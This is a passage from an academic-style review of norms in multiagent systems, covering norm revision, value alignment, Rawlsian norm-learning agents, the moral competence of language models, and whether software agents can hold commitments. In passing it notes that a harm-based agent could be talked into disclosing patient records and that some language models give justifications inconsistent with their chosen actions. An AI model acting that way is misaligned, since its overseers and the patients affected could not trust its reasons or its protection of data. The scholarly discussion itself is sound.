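In the lending example, the regulator can change the non-discrimination norm so that it covers the program's results, and the lender must modify the program or risk violating the new norm. The regulator can also require lenders to monitor their outcomes and report them every quarter. If it can't decide whether the outcome is acceptable, Chopra and Singh suggest it could introduce the monitoring requirement alone. This is useful because the reports would give everyone better evidence before they argue about the norm.

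Software agents could start the process too. *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020) proposes that agents request a norm when they encounter a problem. Specialised agents called synthesisers then propose a norm, write it in explicit form and debate it, and the proposer may have to defend it. The norm goes forward only if a set percentage of the synthesisers agree. On Easyrider, a passenger's agent that kept finding full trains could ask for a limit on returns. But if the travel agencies controlled most of the synthesisers, the limit might never pass.

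Governance therefore depends on who may propose a change, who may vote, and how they judge the outcomes. Chopra and Singh want software to help by measuring how far outcomes depart from norms and by organising arguments and votes. People could use such tools to find that an agency returned 30 of its 40 tickets, but they would still have to decide whether that is shrewd business or an abuse.

Revision also takes time. A better rule next month doesn't help the passenger who can't travel today, or the seller's agent deciding what to do about the brake cables. The marketplace and the register would have to agree on a joint procedure before they could resolve a conflict between their norms.

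### Working from values to norms

Designers can try to avoid later revisions by starting with the stakeholders' values. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) gives a formal way to compare norms. It represents the world as a set of states, with actions that cause transitions between them. Adding a norm changes which transitions occur. The norm aligns with a value to the extent that the new transitions lead to states people prefer in light of that value.

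Suppose Easyrider considers limiting each travel agency to five returned tickets per train. Hoarding becomes expensive, so more paths lead to states in which passengers can book a seat a day ahead. The limit aligns better with passengers' flexibility than the old rule does, but worse with the travel agencies' profit. The method can rank the two rules for each value only after someone has supplied the preferences.

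Noriega and colleagues give designers eleven heuristics for the whole process. The owner, the engineers and the users each choose the values that matter to them. They interpret each value by naming the results that would show it had been achieved and the means of achieving those results. The engineers turn these means into norms or other parts of the system. Each group then measures how satisfied it is with each value and combines the results into an overall assessment. If the assessment is poor, the designers work backwards through the steps and revise them.

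| Value on Easyrider | Who holds it | How the system promotes it | What the system measures | Satisfactory result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Passengers | Late purchases and returns; ticket machines at stations | Tickets sold close to departure | More than 10% of all sales |
| Adequate return on investment | The railway company | Attractive fares and marketing; extra carriages when needed | Occupied seats in each carriage | 60% to 80% |
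| Accountability and transparency | Users and owner | Reports of relevant transactions | The reports issued | At least all that the law requires |

This makes disagreements easier to locate. Two people who both favour "flexibility" may find that one wants late bookings and the other wants refunds. But the measure can fail in the same way as the norm. When the travel agency returns its hoarded tickets ten minutes before departure, people waiting at the station may buy them. Sales close to departure then rise, and by this measure Easyrider would appear to have become more flexible.

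The heuristics also give some people more influence than others. Users' values take precedence when the groups evaluate the system, but the owner makes the final decision on the overall assessment. Indirect stakeholders, such as residents of the cities the trains serve, don't take part in the decisions. If the groups can't agree, Noriega and colleagues suggest changing how the assessment combines values, simplifying the measurements or relaxing the thresholds. Easyrider could therefore come to count as aligned without improving, if its users accepted a lower standard.

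In a follow-up, *Addressing the Value Alignment Problem through Online Institutions*, Noriega, Verhagen and colleagues state that their method assumes stakeholders can agree on values, goals and how to measure them, and that observable facts are enough to measure how well the institution aligns with a value. The institution must also comply with the law and social norms around it, so the method offers little help where those are unjust. Noriega and colleagues acknowledge that some of their heuristics together amount to a weak form of consequentialism, which is a position in the dispute between ethical theories that Chopra and Singh hoped agents could avoid.

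### Learning norms that favour the worst off

Norms can also arise without a designer, when agents adapt to one another until most behave the same way. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms that emerge without oversight may become entrenched or exclude agents that don't conform. Some researchers therefore give learning agents a principle of fairness, Rawls's maximin, which gives priority to improving the position of whoever is worst off.

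Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, tested a method called Cha at a simulated crossroads with no traffic lights. Each vehicle learned from experience whether to go or stop when it was about to collide with another. With equal traffic in both directions, north-south vehicles gained priority in 508 of 1,000 runs and east-west vehicles in the other 492. When north-south traffic was 30% heavier, east-west vehicles learned to stop. This kept the average delay low but made a few vehicles wait much longer than the rest.

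The researchers then added what they call guilt, a penalty for going ahead of a vehicle that has suffered much more delay:

guilt = −β × max(other vehicle's cost − own cost − c, 0)

Here β, the weight of guilt, is 0.5, and c, the amount of inequality a vehicle tolerates, is 4. If the other vehicle's accumulated cost is 10 points higher, the penalty is 0.5 × (10 − 4), or 3 points. These penalties build up until a vehicle with priority learns to give way.

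Without guilt, 650 vehicles had the longest delay, six steps of simulated time. With guilt, 225 of them waited five steps or fewer, but the longest delay was still six steps. Mean travel time with Cha was 18.55% lower than with traffic lights that respond to arriving vehicles, and 11.79% lower than with an earlier learning method called Silk. Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of guilt, because Cha also differs from both alternatives in other ways.

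In *Macro Ethics for Governing Equitable Sociotechnical Systems*, Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022) argue more generally that reasoning in these systems needs ethical principles for cases where norms conflict or designers misjudge people's values. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2024) built agents that use maximin. They object to agents that learn norms only by copying existing behaviour, because such agents may perpetuate unethical norms. For example, an agent that learned from the health insurers' past decisions would learn to refuse people who are ill.

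In one simulation, four agents gather berries, lose health over time and die if their health runs out. In one version, each agent may harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more berries than others. An agent can eat a berry or throw it to another agent. After each action, a Rawlsian agent compares the lowest well-being among the agents with what it was before the action. It gains 0.4 points if that minimum rose, and loses 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else.

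These points change which action earns the most. An ordinary agent earns 1.0 for eating a berry and 0.5 for throwing one. A Rawlsian agent earns 0.8 for eating, but only 0.4 if it could have helped the worst-off agent instead, because it then loses 0.4. If it throws a berry that helps that agent, it earns 0.5 plus 0.4, or 0.9. The Rawlsian agents developed more cooperative norms, such as throwing a berry when they were in good health, had some berries and saw that a neighbour was doing badly. The researchers counted a behaviour as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it.

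The results come from 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps each. Well-being here is an estimate of how long an agent can survive on its health and stored berries.

| Average result with unequal allotments | Ordinary agents | Rawlsian agents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 means perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
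| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Length of episode in steps | 47.36 | 48.19 |

As expected, agents rewarded for helping the worst off did so. The rise in total well-being is more informative, because a fairer distribution could have reduced the total. The difference in the fewest berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the effect on survival was negligible.

Woodgate and colleagues, not the agents, chose the principle of favouring the worst off, and they acknowledge that other principles may recommend different actions. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), language-model agents negotiate how to divide resources. The paper considers several principles, including utilitarian, egalitarian, Rawlsian and libertarian ones, and notes that no single allocation is best under all of them.

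Designers could let the agents choose a principle themselves. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) uses AI agents to repeat an experiment in which people chose among four principles of fairness as if they didn't know their own place in society. It also tests whether the agents' choices depend on the underlying model and the language of the personas they are given. If the choices depend on the model, a company could change which principle its system chooses by switching to another model.

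Even designers who agree on maximin have to decide who is worst off. In the berry simulation this is easy, because well-being depends only on health and berries. For the mortgage lender, the worst-off person might be an applicant who can't buy a home because the program rejected her, or a borrower who loses his home because the program approved a loan he couldn't repay. Designers who gave priority to the applicant would have the program lend more freely than designers who gave priority to the borrower.

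## Whether following norms is acting for moral reasons

An agent can follow a good norm without responding to anything that makes it good. Suppose a woman's employer asks a hospital for her medical record, which shows that she has epilepsy. She would probably lose her job if he read it. The hospital forbids disclosure without the patient's written consent, and she hasn't given it. Either of two software agents might handle the request, and both would send the employer the same refusal letter. A rule-based agent looks up the hospital's rules, finds the ban and refuses. A harm-based agent works out that disclosure would harm the patient and refuses for that reason.

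Then the hospital repeals the rule. If both agents are assigned to answer requests unless they find a reason not to, the rule-based agent sends the record and the harm-based agent still refuses. They also act differently when the rule conflicts with the patient's interests, as when she is unconscious in another city and an emergency doctor there needs to know which medicines she takes.

| Situation | Rule-based agent | Harm-based agent |
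|---|---|---|
| The employer asks; the rule is in force | Refuses | Refuses |
| The employer asks; the hospital has repealed the rule | Sends the record | Refuses |
| The emergency doctor asks; the rule is in force | Refuses | Sends the record |
| The emergency doctor asks; the hospital has repealed the rule | Sends the record | Sends the record |

If the rule and the patients' interests agree in most requests, the hospital can't tell from a long record of compliance which kind of agent it has bought. It might still prefer the rule-based one, because an employer with a convincing story about wanting to help could persuade a harm-based agent to disclose patient information, while a rule-based agent would still require written consent.

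### Conforming, following and acting from duty

An agent conforms to a rule if it does what the rule requires, for whatever reason. An agent whose network connection has failed conforms to the ban on disclosure because it can't send anything. To follow the rule, an agent must withhold the record because of the rule. The rule-based agent does this, but the harm-based agent only conforms, since it never consults the rule. Some philosophers add that following a rule requires taking part in a practice whose members correct one another, a condition that matters most for promises.

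In 1785, Immanuel Kant drew a related distinction between acting in accordance with duty and acting from duty. His example is a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same price as everyone else. If the shopkeeper does this only because it is good for business, he acts in accordance with the duty to be honest but not from it.

Neither hospital agent fits Kant's idea of acting from duty very well. The rule-based agent acts on the hospital's rules rather than the moral law. The harm-based agent is more like Kant's example of a person who helps others out of sympathy. Kant considered such acts right but lacking in true moral worth. Many philosophers now use a looser standard, on which an agent acts for a moral reason if it does the right thing because of what makes it right. By this standard, "disclosure would harm her" is a moral reason. "The rules forbid it" can be part of one,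 as when a nurse keeps the rule because patients have trusted the hospital to keep it, but the rule-based agent has no such further reason.

### Six positions on what an agent needs

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed the least demanding standard, which requires only interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. The agent and its environment must act on each other, the agent must be able to change its state without an outside prompt, and experience must be able to change the rules that govern those changes. They count such an agent as a moral agent if it can do good or harm. Their best argument is that observers can check these conditions but can't directly observe an agent's intentions. The account also lets people identify a program as the source of a harm that no person intended.

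Under Floridi and Sanders's conditions, either hospital agent would count as a moral agent if it learned from experience, and so would a spam filter that learns, provided it can do good or harm. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) calls such accounts "highly revisionary". Floridi and Sanders don't consider why an agent withheld the record, so their conditions can't be used to distinguish the two agents.

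Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, require autonomy with respect to the ethical constraints themselves. They adopt two of Moor's four kinds of ethical machine but classify agents without examining their internal logic. An agent is implicitly ethical if it cannot violate an expectation. It is explicitly ethical if some theory of ethical action predicts its behaviour better than any known rival, yet nobody can guarantee that it will always act as the theory recommends. They argue that people need explicit agents because the most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to be useful without judgment.

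They also offer a formal test. Let A be the set of actions open to the agent, Gα the actions it treats as permitted, and Gβ the actions that an outside ethical standard permits. Write x ~α y if the agent treats two actions as ethically equivalent, and x ~β y if the outside standard does. C contains the actions that would be evidence of a defect. The agent is explicitly ethical if:

1. whenever x is in Gα and x ~β y, y is also in Gα;
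2. whenever x is in Gβ and x ~α y, y is also in Gβ;
3. some action in A is in neither Gβ nor C, so the agent could do wrong without malfunctioning.

Suppose the hospital's rule forbids emailing records to employers, but the drafter forgot to forbid posting them. Either way of sending the record harms the patient equally, so the two are equivalent under a standard based on harm. The rule-based agent permits posting but not emailing, and so fails condition 1. The harm-based agent passes if it could disclose the record without malfunctioning. But if the drafter fills the gap, the rule-based agent can pass too. The test therefore checks whether an agent sorts its options correctly and deliberately ignores why. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues point out that different ethical theories can recommend the same act, so they put little trust in the reasons a machine gives for its choice.

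Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons in 2015, argue that it matters whether someone acts for the right reasons, and that a machine can't do so even if its decisions match those of the best human beings. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because he longs to kill members of an ethnic group, but who kills only legitimate targets. He does what a good soldier would do, yet something still seems wrong with sending him. Their soldier has a vicious motive, however, while the rule-based agent has no view of the patient at all, which may be less objectionable.

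Purves and his co-authors also argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgment, so nobody can program it. Semler replies that this is a problem with how people program machines. The argument has less force against language models, whose developers don't write out moral judgment as a list of rules.

Kenneth Einar Himma argued in 2009 that the usual conditions for moral agency, such as the ability to deliberate, all presuppose consciousness, so a machine can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious. Carissa Véliz (2021) requires sentience, the capacity to feel things like pleasure and pain, and calls algorithms "moral zombies". In passages that Semler quotes, she argues that people considering an action are motivated by imagining the pleasure or pain it might cause. They need not have felt every kind of pain, but they need some sense of what pain is. The harm-based agent has no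 such sense and handles the patient's harm as a quantity to keep low, much as a purchasing agent handles the price of bicycle chains.

Semler argues that an agent without consciousness could still act for moral reasons. It would need to be able to act intentionally, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons. She divides responding to reasons into three abilities, which she illustrates with a man whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. He has to notice the risk to the bystander, count it against taking that route, and be able to change his decision accordingly. People often have feelings while doing these things, but Semler thinks none of the three abilities requires them.

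Semler tests this with a philosophical zombie, a being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. The zombie harms someone, explains why that was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible. People can also understand the importance of experiences they have never had. They can see that making an octopus suffer is wrong, even though they don't know what an octopus feels. Véliz can answer that those people have at least felt some pain themselves. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes her claim partly speculative. She thinks her opponents have to explain why a little experience would make such a difference.

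Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, rejects the consciousness requirement for a different reason. People competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing whether non-humans are conscious. An obvious objection is that moral agency could require consciousness even if consciousness is hard to verify. Gudmunsen also argues that even a conscious artificial system might respond to moral reasons and still not be responsible for its acts, because it relies on somebody else's moral judgment. The rule-based agent relies completely on the hospital's judgment.

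The dispute about consciousness therefore doesn't affect whether the rule-based agent acts for moral reasons. Purves and his co-authors, Himma, Véliz and Semler would all deny that it does, and the two accounts under which it might count as an agent don't address its reasons. This doesn't refute Chopra and Singh, who speak only of agents acting in a norm-compliant manner. But anyone who calls such an agent ethical can mean only that its conduct met a standard. The harm-based agent is contested because it passes the repeal test, but Semler would also want it to understand why harm matters and to apply that understanding to new situations.

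### Moral rules and conventions

Psychologists have long used a test that resembles the repeal of the hospital's rule. They ask children whether it would be all right to hit a classmate, or to wear pyjamas to school, if the teacher allowed it. Even young children tend to answer that hitting would still be wrong but wearing pyjamas would be fine. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) summarises Elliot Turiel's (1983) account, in which people see moral transgressions as more serious than conventional ones, wrong more generally, and wrong whatever an authority decides.

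Other psychologists doubt that these marks reliably go together. In 1993 Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reported that many people in Brazil and the United States, especially poorer people, judged harmless but offensive acts, such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, to be wrong everywhere. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues found that people were much more willing to accept an officer's whipping of a drunken sailor if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was lawful and customary, although it would have hurt as much then as now. Haidt, and Stich with Chandra Sripada, regard moral judgment as one use of a broader capacity for judging conduct. A defender of Turiel can reply that people may see a hidden harm in the flag case, or may be excusing the officer rather than approving of the whipping.

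A designer can give an agent with only institutional norms two of the marks Turiel uses to distinguish moral rules from conventions. The hospital could make disclosing a record more serious than filing a form late by penalising it more heavily, and it could apply the ban on disclosure at every site it runs. Independence from authority is harder to imitate. Once the hospital repeals the ban, the agent has no objection to disclosure. In this respect it treats the ban as a convention, like a child who has no objection to wearing pyjamas to school once the teacher allows it.

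The designer could make the ban unrepealable. The agent would then refuse the employer whatever the hospital decided, but it would also refuse the emergency doctor. An exception for emergencies would fix that, and with enough exceptions the rule-based agent could match the harm-based one in every case the drafters foresaw. The two agents would differ only in cases the drafters missed, where the hospital has no rule to apply.

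Still, it is slightly wrong to say that the rule-based agent regards moral rules as conventions, because it cannot contrast the two as a child can contrast a dress code with the rule against hitting. Semler thinks it plausible that having moral concepts requires at least the ability to distinguish moral from conventional norms. By that standard, the agent has no moral concepts. A designer could label some norms "moral" and rank them above the others, as Springdrift's developers do, but the agent would then be accepting the distinction itself on the designer's authority.

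The outcome of the psychological dispute affects how much the agent differs from ordinary people. If Turiel is right, the agent lacks something that most children have. The difference is smaller if his critics are right that people, too, sometimes let custom decide whether a harmful act is acceptable.

### Tests on language models

A language model that refuses to disclose a patient's information can write a moving explanation of how disclosure would harm the patient, whatever actually led it to refuse. Julia Haas and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) therefore distinguish moral performance, the ability to give morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, the ability to give them because of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains their "facsimile problem", which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments.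 *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two further difficulties they raise: moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives.

The distinction matters in practice for a hospital that can't test every request in advance. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author works, Haas and colleagues think proof of competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. Few tests provide such proof. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts* and found that they mostly check whether models match human judgments on carefully prepared cases.

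Such cases are easier for the model because the writer has already chosen the details that matter and described them with words like "steal" or "lie". *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. Six models and a group of lay people answered questions about 12 published cases, and 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 12 new cases that contained irrelevant details and less morally loaded language. The percentages below, converted from their estimates, show how often assessors would prefer a model's answer to the lay answer when asked which better identified the morally important features.

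| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Three models did significantly worse than lay people on the new cases, but none did on the published ones. This suggests models rely partly on cues the case writers supply. The differences are modest, though, and the new cases changed the situations, the wording and the amount of detail at once. The researchers also compared the models with lay answers they had picked as the best available. In the second experiment, the assessors rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, so they may not have been very good at recognising careful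 moral reasoning. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Seth Lazar, who worked on that study, later co-wrote a more optimistic one. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar 2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark that scores models' analyses of dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the checklists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included, while the same models' ordinary answers covered 68% to 72%. They also had a model rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that it judged too specific, which raised the average score for ordinary answers from 70.9 to 89.3.

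Some of that rise is expected, since more general criteria are easier to satisfy. The checklist result is also weaker evidence of moral competence than it seems. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, so listing considerations may require little more than having read about them. Zhu and Lazar write that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons. They also cite Shaw and colleagues, who found that irrelevant emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

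Other researchers have used Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development to classify the reasons models give. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (2023) explains that people at Kohlberg's conventional level reason about approval, law and social order, while those at the post-conventional level develop principles of their own. Unlike Turiel, who uses "conventional" for a type of rule, Kohlberg uses it for a way of reasoning about any rule. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models, whatever their size, overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages, but that some gave justifications inconsistent with the actions they chose. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that high scores on a test based on Kohlberg's theory drop substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt,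 as one would expect if the models were matching particular wording.

A model's answers can't fully show what produced them, so Liga and colleagues looked inside 14 small models. They used 227 pairs of short phrases, such as one about comforting a crying child and one about mocking the child, and had the models complete each phrase with or without the word "morally". Some pairs differed morally, some differed in etiquette, prudence, artistic quality or the use of evidence, and others described better and worse things or situations. Five people who didn't know the intended categories had checked the pairs.

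The researchers located attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another, whose output changed the models' moral verdicts. These heads had about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about etiquette and the other non-moral norms, with a ratio of 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. Many internal features that had looked moral responded mostly to the word itself. The models could still distinguish the standards. When the researchers had them complete a phrase with "is a matter of", they gave the category chosen by the human checkers the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time. But this distinction had little influence on the verdicts. Interfering with it weakened the preference for the morally better phrase by only 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

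These models therefore judge a theft and a rude remark with largely the same components, roughly as Haidt, Sripada and Stich think people do. This doesn't show that the models treat the rule against theft as a convention, because the pairs varied what someone did, not whether an authority had allowed it. A model could use the same components for both judgments and still answer that theft would be wrong without a law against it. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that companies use as agents.

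The four situations in the patient-record case would make a more direct test. Researchers could give a model tools for sending records, then vary the rule and the harm separately, along with details that shouldn't matter, such as how emotionally the employer writes. They could write new cases so that the model couldn't rely on familiar ones. If its refusals depended on the harm and not on the wording, that would be good evidence for the part of Semler's account that requires decisions to change with the reasons. Researchers could strengthen this evidence by altering the model's internal representation of the harm and checking whether the refusals disappeared.

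They still couldn't rule out every other explanation because, as Dyrkolbotn and colleagues note, any finite set of observations fits more than one ethical theory. A perfect score also wouldn't persuade Himma or Véliz, who would say that the model feels nothing about the patient. A poor score would be easier to interpret. If the model could describe exactly what the employer would do with the record, but sent it as soon as the hospital repealed the rule, the harm to the patient had not been its reason for refusing.

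## Whether a software agent can be bound by a commitment

When the bicycle company's purchasing agent orders saddles and they arrive on time, somebody owes the seller 1,200 dollars. So far the company has been the debtor, and the program has only sent the messages. But the formula for a commitment only requires that some x owe something to some y, so the marketplace could enter the program itself as x. This matters for the norm-based view because, if programs can't have commitments, an agent can only keep or break commitments that belong to somebody else.

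### Public and mental accounts of commitment

In artificial intelligence research of the 1970s, a commitment was internal to one agent and meant that the agent had settled on a belief or a plan. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, recalls that planning programs of the time were designed to make as few of these commitments as possible, to keep options open. When researchers began to study groups of agents in the 1980s, they tried to define commitments between agents in terms of mental states too, including mutual belief, in which each party believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end.

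Singh distinguished two kinds of commitment that this approach treated as one. A psychological commitment is an agent's attachment to its own plan, and a social commitment is what a debtor owes a creditor. Either can exist without the other. The purchasing agent may be committed to its plan to buy frames next week without having promised this to anyone, or it may have accepted an offer and have no plan to pay. Singh therefore argued in 1999 that social commitments could not be defined in terms of psychological ones.

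Ordinary promises support the view that a commitment can bind a party that never intended to keep it. A tenant who signs a lease while secretly planning to skip the rent still owes the rent. The case is stronger for software. If a debt depended on the program's intentions, a company could escape it by claiming that its agent had never meant to pay, and the seller could not check.

According to Singh, social conventions determine what a message commits its sender to, whatever the sender intends. A merchant's price quote commits the merchant to sell at that price, but traders in the capital markets treat a broker's stock quote only as information.

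Singh's definition permits a program to be bound as a debtor because it contains no test for who or what is eligible. Under it, a marketplace could list a vending machine as the debtor for the drinks it fails to deliver. But his view of commerce doesn't need the program to be bound, since he, like Noriega and colleagues, treats agents in commerce as representatives of their principals.

### Fenoglio's three conditions

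The computer scientist Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models undertake no commitments at all. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who describes conversation as a practice of giving and asking for reasons. To assert something is to take on a commitment, which others may ask the speaker to justify. Participants keep score of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say. Fenoglio thinks that when a person talks to a language model, only the person keeps score. He sets out three conditions that make the exchange asymmetric:

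1. **Correctness:** only the human receiver decides whether an output is accurate, relevant or appropriate.
2. **Accountability:** only humans bear commitments and the consequences of acting on an output.
3. **Standing:** an output counts for something only if people take it up, even if they do so by rejecting it.

He holds that these conditions apply however capable the model is, though people are more likely to forget them when the model is better. On his account, undertaking a commitment means occupying a position in a practice where others can challenge one's actions, impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements, and where one bears the loss oneself. No test of behaviour can show that a system occupies such a position, just as making good speeches doesn't make someone a member of parliament.

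But voters can make someone a member of parliament, and Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the position they lack. He rules out only that a machine could acquire it "from its own side". This concession weakens his second condition. If people confer the position, then "only humans bear commitments" is true because of the rules people have adopted so far, though it may remain true for a very long time.

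Fenoglio's third condition is hard to apply when two programs trade with each other. Suppose the purchasing agent orders brake cables, the seller's agent accepts, and no employee reads either message. He says that such exchanges remain meaningful as long as people later interpret them and answer for them. Yet the two companies have a contract before anyone has interpreted the messages. He could reply that people took up the messages in advance when they adopted the marketplace's rules. This is a fair reply, but it stretches the idea of uptake a long way, because one human decision then gives standing to millions of messages that nobody reads.

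Neither Fenoglio nor Singh thinks that a commitment depends on what happens inside the program, but they disagree about what it takes to be a debtor. Singh requires only that a message create the relation under the group's conventions, while Fenoglio also requires that the debtor be able to answer a challenge, suffer a sanction and hold others to their commitments.

### Testing a present-day agent

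Suppose the company rebuilds its purchasing agent on a language model and the marketplace records the agent itself as the debtor. The saddles arrive, thirty days pass, and no one has paid the seller.

The agent can answer the seller's complaint by looking up the order, admitting that payment is late, giving a reason and proposing a new date. The reason may be inaccurate, but people also give inaccurate reasons for late payment. If answering means taking part in an exchange of challenges and replies, current agents can do it. Fenoglio would object that the agent only produces text that the seller assesses, but this objection assumes its own conclusion, that the agent isn't a participant.

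It is harder to say whether a software agent can be sanctioned. The marketplace could lower the agent's rating, suspend its account or take its deposit. If the agent learns from penalties, a sanction can improve its conduct by making it more likely to pay on time. But the company bears the loss, because the deposit was its money and it goes without chains while the account is suspended. The company could also register the same program under a new name.

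The agent can monitor what others owe. If a seller fails to deliver, the agent can demand a refund, refuse to order again and post a poor rating, probably more reliably than a busy clerk would. However, the refund is due because the marketplace's rules give the company a claim. The agent has no bank account of its own to receive the money. Fenoglio makes a related point about experiments in which interacting language models settled on shared conventions. He calls these conventions stable patterns that become norms only if people at some stage treat them as norms.

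A debtor also has to remain identifiable until the debt falls due, but the software vendor might replace the underlying model after two weeks, or the company might run five copies of the agent at once. If the new version inherits the account and the records, the marketplace can treat it as the same debtor. But then it is the account that persists, because the company keeps it open.

The agent is therefore reasonably good at answering and at monitoring other people's promises, but bad at bearing a loss and remaining the same party. To do better, it would need money, a registered identity and a right to make claims in its own name. Institutions grant these things, and companies already have them.

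### Companies as debtors

Singh uses the example of a corporation to show that something with many parts can enter into contracts as if it were an individual. A company can owe 1,200 dollars even though it has no feelings, so being legally bound doesn't require consciousness. Acting for moral reasons might.

The philosopher Christian List developed the comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He regards both organisations and some artificial systems as non-human, goal-directed agents. He and Philip Pettit had shown earlier that a group's decision need not match what most of its members think. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to buy from a new supplier, and each thinks the company should buy only if the supplier is reliable and the price is fair.

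| Director | Is the supplier reliable? | Is the price fair? | Should the company buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on the two questions separately and buys when both answers are yes, the company commits itself to a purchase that two of its three directors oppose. The commitment belongs to the company and isn't a summary of the directors' intentions.

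List tentatively concludes that artificial systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible agents and hold limited rights. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if developers have built them to function as moral agents or another party takes on the liability.

A critic can answer that every company contains people. Ana, Ben and Carla can read a complaint, feel ashamed of it and change the company's policy, and a court can order them to appear. On this view, people in the company do everything that Fenoglio requires of a debtor. The voting example doesn't refute this, because the directors chose the procedure and can abandon it when they dislike the results.

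The company comparison therefore removes the objection that a debtor must have a mind of its own, but leaves open whether a debtor must include people. Owners can leave debts with a company that has no assets, and the law deals with this through rules on accounts, directors' duties and insolvency. If a marketplace accepted programs as debtors without similar rules, an owner such as the bicycle company could easily let its agent run up debts, then delete the agent and keep the goods.

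### Robots in institutional roles

Norms attach to roles, so an agent that can't occupy a role may not be subject to its norms. Miller (2025) argues in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action* that existing robots can fill some simple organisational roles but no institutional ones.

Miller's argument starts with two men lifting a piano onto a truck, one at each end. Both aim to get the piano onto the truck, and neither can do it alone. Miller calls such a shared aim a collective end. Two robots could also lift the piano and adjust to each other's movements, but he says they would be carrying out a function somebody had programmed into them. He calls this a joint "doing". Robots that repeatedly moved and stored furniture in a warehouse might fill an organisational role in this way.

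An institutional role, such as doctor or police officer, comes with rights and duties, many of them moral. These rights and duties derive partly from the good that the institution exists to provide, such as healthcare or security. Miller thinks robots can't occupy these roles for two reasons. First, they don't choose their ultimate ends, and people in institutions have to keep working out what their shared ends require as circumstances change. Second, robots can't recognise a moral duty or act for its sake. He adds that an office-holder answers to authority, whereas a robot may be subject only to causal control. It may simply respond to an order as a signal, without seeing, as an employee can, that the manager is entitled to give it.

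By this standard, the purchasing agent performs the buyer's tasks but does not hold the buyer's role. The company or its staff hold that role and owe the money. Miller's account also supports the critic of the company comparison. He treats an organisation's actions as layers of joint action by its members, so a company's promise is ultimately something people do together.

The argument about ends is weaker than the argument about duties, because many junior clerks have roles and duties without ever helping to decide their employer's purpose. A clerk could object to a new policy or resign, but a language model can also object to an instruction, and some models refuse certain tasks. Miller's claim that complex institutional work is too particular for machines to learn from past data is empirical, and he limits his analysis to existing robots.

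His claim about duties depends on the premise that robots aren't moral agents, which is the point in dispute. Even if he is right, it may not matter much in the saddle example. A buyer can fulfil the duty to pay without caring about the seller, and most sellers ask for nothing more than payment. It matters more in a role such as nursing, where patients rely on somebody to notice when following the rules would harm them.

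### Contracts made by electronic agents

The law has so far bound the user of a software agent, leaving open whether the agent itself can be bound. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 adds that the agent's action must be legally attributable to the person to be bound. A model law on automated contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

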